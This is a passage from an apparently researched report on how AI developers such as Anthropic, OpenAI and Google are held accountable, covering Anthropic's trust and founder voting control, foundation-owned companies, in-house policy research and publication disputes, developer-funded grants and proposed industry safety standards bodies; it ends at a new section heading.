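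Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's design mainly because, under the terms announced in 2023, a large enough majority of stockholders could end the trust without the trustees' consent, a power they call a "kill switch". They expect it to work mostly as a deterrent, because trustees who want to keep their positions will avoid decisions that nearly all investors strongly oppose. Fried told Gioino that guardians could push the company in a certain direction, "but they can't go too far".

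Critics such as Stein-Perlman see this as the trust's main defect. Anthropic created the trust because stockholders' interests can diverge from the public's, and a trust that stockholders can abolish is least reliable when the two diverge most. Fried and Reiter concede that the switch makes guardians more likely to do too little, but they think investors would not use it if humanity were in danger, partly for fear of public criticism or government intervention.

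That assumption is hard to rely on because people will probably still disagree about the danger when the trustees have to act. Stockholders would be weighing a definite loss against a forecast that executives may call exaggerated, and a justified objection can look unreasonable before the harm occurs. But trustees can also be wrong, and an unnecessary delay also harms the public. Fried and Reiter add that if a guardian stops one company, a rival without guardians may take the opportunity, so even a correct objection may achieve little.

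To decide between the two views, we would need to see the trust's directors block a profitable model over the objections of most stockholders, and then learn how dangerous the model was. If the stockholders removed the directors, that would count in favour of the switch if the model was harmless and against it if the model was dangerous. If they left the directors in place and the danger proved real, Fried and Reiter's assumption would be much more plausible. A company that withholds a model may never learn how dangerous it was, but a competitor's release of a similar one could show this. Trustees may also drop a sound objection because they fear the switch, and only minutes or later testimony would reveal that.

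The existing evidence slightly favours the critics. OpenAI's investors cannot abolish its Safety and Security Committee, yet according to the committee's chair, it has delayed models twice without provoking a crisis. So guardians whom investors cannot remove can make moderate decisions. Anthropic's trustees, whose position was less secure, have no public record of delaying anything. However, the delays at OpenAI may have hurt the company very little.

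### What the founders' votes change

The paper appeared in May 2026, before Anthropic listed, and two of its reasons for considering Anthropic safer for investors no longer hold as written. Fried and Reiter noted that certain board decisions could require approval from either 61% of the directors or a director elected by preferred stockholders. The four directors chosen by the trust make up 57% of the board, too few to reach 61% on their own. But loops reports that the charter no longer contained that rule by October, and the listing then ended the preferred stockholders' right to a seat.

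The larger change is in who can use the kill switch to end the trust. Fried and Reiter expected new share issues to dilute the founders, making it harder for them to protect the trust from other investors. Instead, the founders received a fixed 50.1% of the general vote. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast that vote. Outside investors therefore probably cannot end the trust without the founders. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders could end it with the employees' help.

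This weakens the case for Anthropic's design, though not the general argument about guardians. Outside investors can no longer count on removing trustees who harm them, and have to trust the founders to act. They may have some reason to trust them, because the founders would lose far more money from a bad decision than trustees with no shares. At the offer price, each founder's ordinary shares were worth about $20 billion, and each would keep about $4 billion even after the giveaway they have promised.

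By the paper's logic, the founders have also become a kind of mission guardian, because they describe themselves as stewards of the mission and investors cannot outvote them. Unlike the trustees, they also run the company, so the change should not reassure critics who feared that the trust was too weak. Trustees who once had to worry about angering a large majority of investors may now have the same worry about the executives.

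### Companies that foundations have controlled for decades

Defenders of mission guardians can point to northern Europe, where foundations have controlled large companies for generations. A foundation has controlled the brewer Carlsberg since the 1880s, and the foundation that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk traces its history to the 1920s. The Scott Trust has owned the *Guardian* newspaper since 1936.

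Steen Thomsen, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, has spent much of his career studying such companies. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that listed Danish companies under foundation control performed at least as well as others. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) found that foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. These results count against the view that a company needs owners with money at stake. They do not prove that foundations make companies last, because founders tend to give foundations businesses that are already successful.

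Fried and Reiter answer that the foundations' missions rarely conflict with profit. Their examples are Novo Nordisk and the American chocolate maker Hershey, whose controlling trust supports a school. The same reasoning applies to Carlsberg.

| Company | Outside investors | Could the mission require a large sacrifice of profit? |
|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | Yes | Rarely; the foundation pays for medical research out of the company's profits |
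| Carlsberg | Yes | Rarely; the foundation pays for science and culture in the same way |
| Hershey | Yes | Rarely; the school depends on the company's dividends |
| The *Guardian* | No | Yes; the trust exists to protect the paper's independence |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, although its Foundation also gains from profit |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, and its trust has no claim on profit |

This is a good answer to the Danish evidence. Novo Nordisk's foundation forced out most of the company's independent directors in late 2025 because it wanted a faster commercial recovery. The *Guardian* is a better example of a costly mission, since the Scott Trust has supported the paper through many years of losses. But the trust uses an endowment built largely from the sale of other businesses, and no outside stockholder loses money as a result. No company on the list has combined outside investors with an expensive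 mission for decades without a public conflict. Ben & Jerry's came closest, with about 20 years.

The Danish research is more useful on how to organise a foundation's control of a company. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) found that companies did better when the foundation kept some distance from their management. Anthropic's trustees, who do not sit on the company's board, fit that pattern better than OpenAI's Foundation, which shares most of its directors with the business. Danish foundations of this kind also answer to a public authority, and OpenAI's answers to two attorneys general, but Anthropic's trust has no such supervisor.

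The comparison is weakest on money. Foundation-owned companies can usually grow at a pace their profits allow, but Carlsberg wanted to grow faster. Its foundation had been required to own a majority of the shares. In 2007 it changed that rule while keeping a majority of the votes, and the next year the brewer sold new shares to help pay for a large acquisition. Anthropic raised far more in a single sale, and, as Zinner notes, the seven companies that bought $26 billion of stock privately accepted shares without general votes. So guardians do not necessarily lose control when a company needs outside capital, at least while investors are eager to buy.

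Investors who dislike a company's guardians may be less accommodating when it needs money. They do not need a kill switch then, because they can refuse to buy new shares. An AI developer with tens of billions of dollars of computing bills due within a year may not be able to wait for better terms, as a profitable brewer can. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure stood in the way of a listing at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement.

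## Policy research inside the developers: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Trustees and foundation directors learn most of what they know about a company's products from the company. Legislators and the public know even less, because they cannot see how people use a chatbot at work or what an unreleased model can do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google employ researchers who can see both and who study AI's effects on society. These researchers are a useful check only if they can publish findings that hurt their employer.

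### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic created the Anthropic Institute in March 2026 by combining three of its research teams. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what Anthropic's models can do, including in hacking. Societal Impacts studies how people use Claude, and Economic Research tracks AI's effects on jobs and growth. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* puts the initial staff at about 30.

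Anthropic announced three founding hires. Matt Botvinick, a former research director at Google DeepMind, leads work on AI and the rule of law. Anton Korinek, an economist, is on leave from a professorship at the University of Virginia, which he could presumably return to if he left the company. Zoë Hitzig studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI and left after OpenAI decided to put advertisements in ChatGPT.

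Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, leads the Institute. He had been head of public policy for more than five years, and Sarah Heck took over that job when he moved. Separating research from the policy team makes sense because that team promotes positions Anthropic has already settled on, such as support for export controls. But Clark also has a founder's vote and roughly $20 billion in shares. A co-founder can protect researchers from other executives better than a hired director could, but few people would lose more money from a damaging report.

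Anthropic does not appear to have published rules on who approves the Institute's papers, how its budget is set, what data its researchers may see or when they can be dismissed. The public has only Clark's assurances. When Field asked him, in *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight*, what would happen if the research made the company look bad, Clark replied that the founders had "similar values" about disclosure, and that he and Dario Amodei had agreed the week before that transparency mattered even when it caused bad publicity.

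Clark also had "no concerns" about funding, although a dispute with the US government had put at least hundreds of millions of dollars of that year's revenue at risk. The Institute has no fixed share of Anthropic's computing power. The company reserves some for pretraining and allocates the rest week by week according to "what seems most important". Clark expected no conflicts over this, but a commercial product could easily seem more important in a busy week.

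Clark also made a business argument, telling Field that "people tend to buy trust" and that safety research is therefore a profit center. This gives Anthropic a lasting reason to fund the Institute, but a weaker reason to publish a study that would reduce customers' trust in Claude.

### The agenda and the trust

Anthropic's (2026) research agenda, published on May 7, covers AI's spread through the economy, new threats and how to withstand them, the behaviour of AI systems in everyday use, and the use of AI to speed up research, including AI research. Some of its questions are uncomfortable for a company that sells AI, such as how people will become experts if AI does the work that used to train them, whether large firms will have more reason to watch their workers, and whether AI companies could slow the technology's spread in particular industries. Anthropic also asks who should be able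 to slow AI development if AI systems start rapidly improving themselves.

The agenda also has no questions about the market power of AI developers, the use of copyrighted work in training, or the electricity that data centers use. Anthropic invites feedback and says the agenda will change, so outsiders can propose these topics, but Anthropic decides whether to study them.

Anthropic wrote the agenda with the Long-Term Benefit Trust and expects the Institute's work to become an important source of evidence for the trustees. That evidence could make them better informed, since none of them specialises in AI. Anthropic does not say in the agenda whether trustees may commission a study, or whether they receive findings before executives can change them.

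### Two studies of jobs

In early December, Anthropic's *Research* page listed 97 posts by the Institute's three teams, including work from before the merger. Their research on jobs is a good test of their independence, because Anthropic has commercial and political interests in the findings.

*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) introduced a measure called "observed exposure" a few days before the launch. Earlier measures mostly estimated which tasks a language model could do in theory. Observed exposure combines such estimates with data on how people use Claude at work, and gives more weight to cases in which Claude does a task by itself than to those in which it assists someone. Fortune (2026) reported that actual use was a fraction of what was feasible in most sectors.

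They then used US government survey data to compare workers in more and less exposed occupations, and found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed jobs since ChatGPT's release. Their method could detect a large shock, such as a doubling of unemployment in those jobs from 3% to 6%, but might miss a small one. Among people aged 22 to 25, the rate of starting work in exposed occupations fell by about 14% compared with 2022. That result was barely statistically significant, and the decline did not extend to older workers. TechInformed notes that three days later Anthropic corrected one chart that had the labels for the most exposed and unexposed groups reversed.

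The paper was awkward for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. *The Entry Point Is Closing*, a newsletter article, noted that Anthropic's own researchers had found limited evidence of this so far. In June, Amodei suggested that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". A month later, McCrory wrote that he and his colleagues saw no significant effect on the US labor market, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's economists can apparently contradict its chief executive in public without losing their jobs, at least on a forecast.

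It is harder to tell whether the finding hurt the company. A reassuring result helps a developer that faces public anger about jobs. An alarming one would have hurt Anthropic politically, but it would also have given employers evidence that Claude can replace expensive labor. Since Anthropic could benefit commercially from either result, the direction of the finding is little evidence of how free the researchers were.

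The second study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), examined the company's own workforce. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) describes how the four researchers combined personnel records, calendars, Slack messages, logs of AI agents' activity and managers' scorecards from job interviews. They also interviewed 17 employees. By August 2026, agents directed by employees were working about six hours for every hour a person worked. The share of technical hires who were junior had fallen from 27% to 9% since early 2025.

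Anthropic may have more junior technical employees than before, even though their share of the technical staff has fallen. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that the share fell from 21% to 14%, but that the company tripled in size over the past year. If the technical staff also tripled, say from 100 people to 300, the number of junior employees would have doubled from 21 to 42.

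The study's case that AI caused the shift is plausible but incomplete. In an April survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Employees also produced more as they adopted new tools. But Anthropic had become rich and famous in the same period, and could attract experienced people who might not have joined a smaller company. People may also adopt a new tool when they have more work, which would make the tool look more productive than it is. Managers who build AI may also credit it too readily.

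Outside researchers questioned the study's purpose. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said it took the perspective of "a company that wants to sell shares" and noted that no outside auditor had assessed it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), a summary of a *Guardian* article. Anthropic published the study ten days before it publicly filed its prospectus. The study reported good news for investors, including more code per employee and more sales per salesperson, alongside the drop in junior hiring.

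Posada's complaint about auditing is stronger than the one about timing. Anyone can rerun an analysis of government survey data, but nobody outside Anthropic can check its Slack messages or personnel records. Nathan Wilmers, the lead author, was thanked in the March paper for commenting on a draft, and by October he was one of the Institute's researchers. His hiring suggests he is well qualified, but a company that hires its reviewers will need to find other people to review its work.

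The drop in junior hiring was also partly expected. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* reports that Clark had already told the magazine *Reason* that Anthropic was hiring more people with long experience. The study measured a trend that Clark, the head of the Institute, had described publicly, so it does not show what would happen to a finding he disliked.

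A better test would be a study showing that Claude rarely saves customers money, that heavy users become worse at their jobs, or that developers ought to pay for the disruption they cause. None of the Institute's work is known to have lost Anthropic a customer or a political argument. Korinek and his colleagues came closest in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), a model of the US economy in 2030. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* explains that wages and job prospects for knowledge workers worsen in the fastest-growth scenarios. But society is also far richer in those scenarios, so the problem becomes how to share the gains.

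The research may still influence the company. Anthropic says its analyses of cyber threats fed into Project Glasswing, which it cites as a case where its researchers' findings changed how it released technology. Most advisory bodies can't point to that much influence, though reporting that a model finds dangerous software flaws also helps promote the model.

### What outsiders can do with the data

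Defenders of company research can point to outside studies that use it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to others, after allowing for shocks to individual firms. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work instead of assisting with it, and the researchers used Anthropic's published usage data to tell the two apart.

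Data from Anthropic therefore helped independent economists reach a more worrying conclusion than Anthropic's own economists did a few months later. The two papers are compatible because one measures employment and the other mainly unemployment, and because workers under 26 are a small part of the exposed workforce. A slowdown in their hiring can be serious for them without raising unemployment much among exposed workers as a whole.

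Published data is limited because the company decides what to collect and release. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that labs' analyses often answer the labs' own questions, while public datasets overrepresent casual use. To address this, the company ran a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies of Claude usage and did their own analysis. Anthropic collected the data with a tool that protects users' privacy, and it still controlled who took part and what they could see.

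Some subjects require much closer access to the developer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal evidence of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster.

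That reason is credible, and publishing the evidence might have made the race more dangerous. But the Institute's agenda also promised the public more detail on this subject. The arrangement's best feature was METR's right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Readers got a list of the kinds of evidence they were missing. The Institute's researchers have no known right to tell the public when the company removes something from a paper.

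Outsiders who have this much access may also come to depend on the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic said it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and added that pooled or government funding would be better. Employees can study Anthropic's unreleased models but need permission to share their findings, while a university economist who relies on public data needs nothing from the company but cannot study those models.

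### How accurate research can still mislead

Critics of company research can object to selective publication even if every study is accurate. Suppose a developer runs ten honest studies of whether its chatbot improves people's work, and the true effect is zero. By chance, about five will find a small benefit and five a small harm. If the company publishes only the five that found a benefit, readers will see consistent evidence of an effect that does not exist. There is no evidence that Anthropic does this, but outsiders could not detect it, because they see only the published studies. Publicly registering each study before its results are known would largely solve the problem.

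Companies can also use published results selectively. Societal Impacts asked Claude users about their hopes and fears about AI, and nearly 81,000 responded. In her foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei uses the survey to illustrate AI's benefits, with examples such as a lawyer in India who began reading *Hamlet*. The examples may be accurate, but readers can learn more about users' fears from the survey itself.

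Policy staff have the same opportunity. Anthropic's *Economics* page describes its aim as producing reliable data to guide policy, and the company also lobbies governments for particular policies. Its economists therefore help to define a problem that its lobbyists offer to solve. The workforce study, for instance, recommends that technology employers give workers a financial stake in AI's success, which would cost an AI developer less than a tax on automation. But Dario Amodei has also called for wage insurance and a universal basic income, both of which would cost governments a lot and might well lead to higher taxes on AI companies.

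### The economists who left OpenAI

*GPTs are GPTs* (2023), a prominent warning about jobs by OpenAI researchers and a University of Pennsylvania economist, estimated that language models could affect at least half the tasks of about 19% of US workers.

The economic researchers later belonged to AGI Readiness, a team that advised OpenAI on how prepared it and the world were for very capable AI. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. The economists began reporting to the company's first chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Brundage wrote that OpenAI's limits on publishing had become too much for him. He accepted that some limits were reasonable in industry and said he had helped write OpenAI's. That concession and his knowledge of the rules make his account unusually credible.

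Tom Cunningham, an economist on the research team, left in September 2025 and later joined METR. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which relies on a report in *WIRED*. *WIRED*'s sources said that at least one other member of the team had left in recent months, and that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms.

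OpenAI rejected this description. It told *WIRED* that its economists do rigorous work on both the benefits of AI and the disruption it may cause, and that it had expanded the scope of their work since hiring Chatterji. After Cunningham left, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told employees that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects. He argued that it also had to build solutions, because it was putting AI into the world and was not just a research institution.

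The evidence better supports a complaint about the team's direction than one about censorship. Most of the sources were anonymous, and nobody appears to have publicly identified a finished paper that OpenAI refused to release. In the month Cunningham left, the company published *How People Use ChatGPT*, a large study he co-wrote. But researchers who expect a project to be blocked may never start it, which would leave no suppressed paper to find.

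Kwon's argument is reasonable as a description of a company's responsibilities, but it is a poor rule for deciding what to publish. Economists can often measure a problem years before anyone knows how to fix it. If they have to wait for a solution before publishing, the public will learn about the most difficult problems last.

### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

The dispute at Google in 2020 concerned a specific paper, so outsiders can judge it more easily. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote the paper with colleagues and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that ever-larger language models consumed too much energy, absorbed prejudices from training data too large for anyone to inspect, and could mislead people by producing fluent text without understanding it. Google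 was already using such models in its search engine.

Google's internal system approved the paper in October 2020. In November, managers told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of Google's employees. Gebru asked who had objected and how they had reached their decision, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google would not agree to her conditions. On December 2 the company told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. It also cited an email to a group of colleagues in which she had criticised Google's treatment of women and minorities.

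The two sides disagree about almost every step. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, wrote that the authors had submitted the paper for review a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru said she had never resigned and that Google had fired her. Colleagues replied that Google often approved papers at short notice, and that internal reviewers normally looked for trade secrets, not gaps in a paper's literature review.

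Dean may have been right that the paper needed more references. But academic authors routinely revise their work after such criticism, and the conference's reviewers could have raised it. Missing references do not explain why managers asked for a withdrawal and would not say who had objected. Whether Gebru resigned or was fired matters for employment law but makes little difference to whether the paper could be published as written, because Google had already told her that it could not appear with its employees' names.

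Later that month, Reuters reported that Google had added a review of "sensitive topics" earlier in the year. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as facial analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or political views. Reuters found that managers had asked researchers not to portray Google's technology negatively in at least three papers. In one case, a senior manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation systems.

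Companies have legitimate reasons to review papers, since a careless one could reveal customers' data or a security flaw. Lawyers can check for these problems without deciding the paper's tone. Once public relations staff help shape a paper, readers can no longer tell which conclusions came from the research.

More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru, and chief executive Sundar Pichai apologised for how her departure had made some employees doubt their place at the company. In February 2021 Google put Marian Croak, a senior engineer, in charge of its work on responsible AI. It promised clearer rules for reviewing papers and changes to how it handled sensitive departures. It also fired Mitchell that month, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

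In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind, which had absorbed much of Google's AI research, was delaying the release of "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Current and former researchers said it had also become reluctant to release results that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors'. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers about security flaws.

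### Who could stop a paper

| Company | Who could stop a paper | What an author could do |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2020 | Research managers, with legal, policy and public relations staff involved on sensitive topics | Object, leave, or rely on outside co-authors to publish |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Management, through an internal review whose rules are not public | Object, or leave and speak publicly |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Nobody has said publicly; presumably Clark or other executives | No published right of appeal |

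No author at any of the three companies is known to have had a right to appeal to someone outside management. Google could dismiss its own researchers but had no authority over Emily Bender, a co-author and professor in Seattle, so "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was still published. It appeared in March 2021 with a note that it had seven authors and that their employer had required some of them to remove their names. The dispute made the paper far more famous than it would otherwise have been.

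An outside co-author with a permanent job is therefore one of the best protections available, provided that the company's terms for data access don't require its consent to publish. Research that needs inside access is the easiest for a company to stop. Bender and her colleagues relied mostly on published research, so she could finish without Google. A co-author on the study of Anthropic's workforce could not have finished without Anthropic, because the company owns all the records.

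Leaving is the other main recourse. Gebru founded her own research institute, Cunningham went to METR and Hitzig went to Anthropic, so well-known researchers can find other work. A junior analyst or someone whose visa depends on the employer may not have that choice. People who leave also lose access to the company's data, and confidentiality agreements usually limit what they can say about it.

Whistleblowing policies offer some protection, but mainly to people who report danger or misconduct. An economist whose paper on wages has spent six months in review would struggle to show that the delay was either. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, says that only OpenAI had published its full policy before Anthropic did, while Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published theirs only in part or not at all.

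Anthropic could easily fix much of this. It could set a deadline for internal review, limit objections to listed grounds such as privacy and security, and let authors publish under their own names if managers disagree with their conclusions. It could also report each year how many papers it had delayed or stopped. These rules would add little burden if Clark's assurances are accurate, and they would still apply if someone less committed to openness replaced him.

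### From a finding to a consequence

Even a fully independent institute could only inform the public. To hold Anthropic to account in Bovens's sense, someone else would have to use the institute's findings to put pressure on the company. A legislator could cite the fall in junior hiring when questioning Amodei about jobs, a union could use it in negotiations, and a customer could decide that a product was too risky to buy.

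The trust in Anthropic's corporate structure is one possible user of the Institute's research. If the Institute used its access to find that a product was harming people, and executives ignored the finding, the trustees could ask for an explanation and replace directors if the answer was poor.

The connection works only if unfavorable findings reach the trustees. They have a broad right to request information, but they cannot request a study they don't know exists. Anthropic could give the Institute's researchers a standing right to send drafts directly to the trust, including drafts the company has decided not to publish. The company could then protect trade secrets from competitors without withholding the findings from the people who choose its directors.

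## Developers' grants, joint bodies and the evidence on funded research

Developers now put large sums into outside work, some of it through bodies they run together. A university economist can publish without a developer's permission but may still hope for another grant from one. There are decades of evidence on how company funding affects medical research, but only a little on how it affects AI research.

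### Two very large commitments

The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion for health research and for what it calls AI resilience, meaning ways to reduce the technology's risks. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) noted that the Foundation had not said how quickly it would spend the money. In March 2026, the Foundation pledged to give $1 billion over the next year (Beaty, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026). It says this includes early spending toward the $25 billion, as well as money for work on jobs and community programs.

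One billion dollars is less than 1% of what the Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth at the restructuring. US law makes most private foundations distribute about 5% of their assets a year, though the rule does not cover every charity. The Foundation has a fair excuse for spending slowly, since its wealth is mostly shares in a company that has not yet listed, and a new grantmaker that hurries will waste money. Still, at this pace it would need at least 25 years to spend the $25 billion.

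After an open call, the OpenAI Foundation made its first grants, giving $40.5 million to 208 community organizations to spend as they liked, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. A second wave of $9.5 million went to groups already using AI. OpenGrants, a grants-listing site, describes those awards as board-directed. The Foundation has committed another $50 million for 2026.

Unrestricted grants leave the funder little say over a group's work, but OpenAI announced the fund in July 2025, when two attorneys general were still reviewing its restructuring and civic groups were deciding whether to object. That timing may have given groups a reason to keep quiet in the hope of a grant. There is no evidence that any group did so, and EyesOnOpenAI's members clearly did not.

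Anthropic has chosen a looser form. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. At November's offer price, 5% of the outstanding shares would be worth about $55 billion. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, but it is unclear whether each 50% is measured from the baseline or from the previous step. If the company's value tripled from the baseline, the fund could receive another 8% under the first reading but only 4% under the second. Under either reading, the board may decide to add nothing.

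Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) describes the fund as an entity within the company. It is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so moving shares into it does not yet give anything away. Unless some contract prevents it, Anthropic could presumably replace the fund's managers or take the shares back. Anthropic avoided using a charity to keep its options flexible, because it may want to pay particular groups of people directly as well as donate to nonprofits. It has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political giving.

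EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported on October 21 that Anthropic had not disclosed the fund's baseline, its recipients or who would oversee it. Companies like Anthropic also disclose less than charitable foundations do. Brian Mittendorf, who chairs the accounting department at Ohio State University, warned that payments outside conventional charity could make the public benefit harder to assess. The OpenAI Foundation's board has conflicts of interest, but the money already belongs to a charity that two attorneys general supervise. Anthropic counts the fund as part of a pledge of roughly 20% of its shares, most of which depends on its founders and employees keeping their own promises.

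### Grants to universities and think tanks

Researchers receive much smaller sums. Anthropic's separate $200 million commitment to study and address AI's economic effects is the largest recent one of this kind. Other programs differ mainly in who selects the grantees.

| Program | Money | Who runs the selection |
|---|---|---|
| NextGenAI, from March 2025 | $50 million in grants, computing funds and model access for 15 institutions, including Harvard, MIT and Oxford | OpenAI |
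| AI Safety Fund, from October 2023 | More than $10 million from four developers and several philanthropists | The Frontier Model Forum |
| The Alignment Project, from July 2025 | About £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI | The UK AI Security Institute, a government body |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. It helps its members share information about threats and agree on safety practices. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, administered the AI Safety Fund until the institute closed in 2025 and the Forum took over. The researchers therefore lost an intermediary between themselves and the companies. The fund is also tiny for the size of the industry. Anthropic's commitments falling due in the year after September alone average about $10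 million every 75 minutes.

Gifts to policy think tanks are harder to trace. Google announced a $20 million program in 2023 and named the first recipients, which included Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment. But US law generally does not require nonprofits to name their donors publicly, and many that name them give amounts only in broad ranges. *Big Ideas and Big Money* (Freeman and Cleveland-Stout, 2025), a study for the Quincy Institute, examined 50 leading American foreign policy think tanks and found that 18 disclosed little or nothing about their donors. Donor lists also omit the terms of a grant, which matter more than its size, so readers of a think tank's paper on AI regulation usually cannot learn whether a developer chose the topic or saw a draft.

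### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016, which makes it the industry's oldest large joint body. It is a charity that brings companies together with academics, media organizations and civil society groups. The founding companies supported it with multi-year grants, and foundations have paid for some of its projects. The Partnership promised people from outside the companies an equal share of the board seats. On paper, that is more balanced than the Frontier Model Forum, which only developers can join.

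The digital rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. It said in its letter that civil society's role was shrinking and that it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult outside groups systematically. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and doubted that a body including companies that sold the technology would ever support one.

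Events that summer supported the complaint about the Partnership's influence. In June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped or suspended some sales of facial recognition. They did so during nationwide protests over policing and after years of outside research on the technology's errors. The Partnership had no visible part in their decisions.

The Partnership has since produced useful guidance, including a 2023 framework on synthetic media, meaning images, video and sound that AI has made or altered. OpenAI, TikTok and the BBC were among the framework's first supporters and agreed to publish case studies of how they applied it. In Bovens's terms this is the beginning of an account, because companies had to explain particular decisions to an audience. But the Partnership cannot punish a poor explanation, and it appears never to have stopped a member's product or expelled a member for ignoring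 its advice. Either step would be hard for a body that needs companies to keep taking part.

### A safety body run by the industry

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began planning a joint AI standards body, which sounds like a stronger check. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* revealed the talks in September. OpenAI soon confirmed them and traced the idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). In July, Hassabis had called for an American organization that would test the most powerful systems before release. He expected industry to provide most of its money, because it would need top researchers and a great deal of computing power.

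Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight of their planned standards body, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the companies would go ahead without the government and hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies have not said what enforcement powers it would have.

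The proposed model for a joint AI body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms pay for and which can fine brokers or bar them from the business. FINRA gets that power from the law. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals. A voluntary AI body would have neither compulsory membership nor federal oversight. It could expel a developer, but the developer could keep selling its models. Expulsion would hurt the developer only if customers, insurers or governments required membership, which they have not yet agreed to do.

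Other companies object to the plan itself. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez has a commercial interest in saying so, but the worry is reasonable, because three rich companies could write testing rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

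A separate White House accord has moved faster. On September 30, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had promised independent audits and stronger internal controls. The companies accepted deadlines for these promises in early December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Each company will hire an outside auditor by December 31 and have minimum standards for technical safety controls by January 31. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by January 31. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Because each company hires its own auditor, an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient.

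### What sponsorship does to medical research

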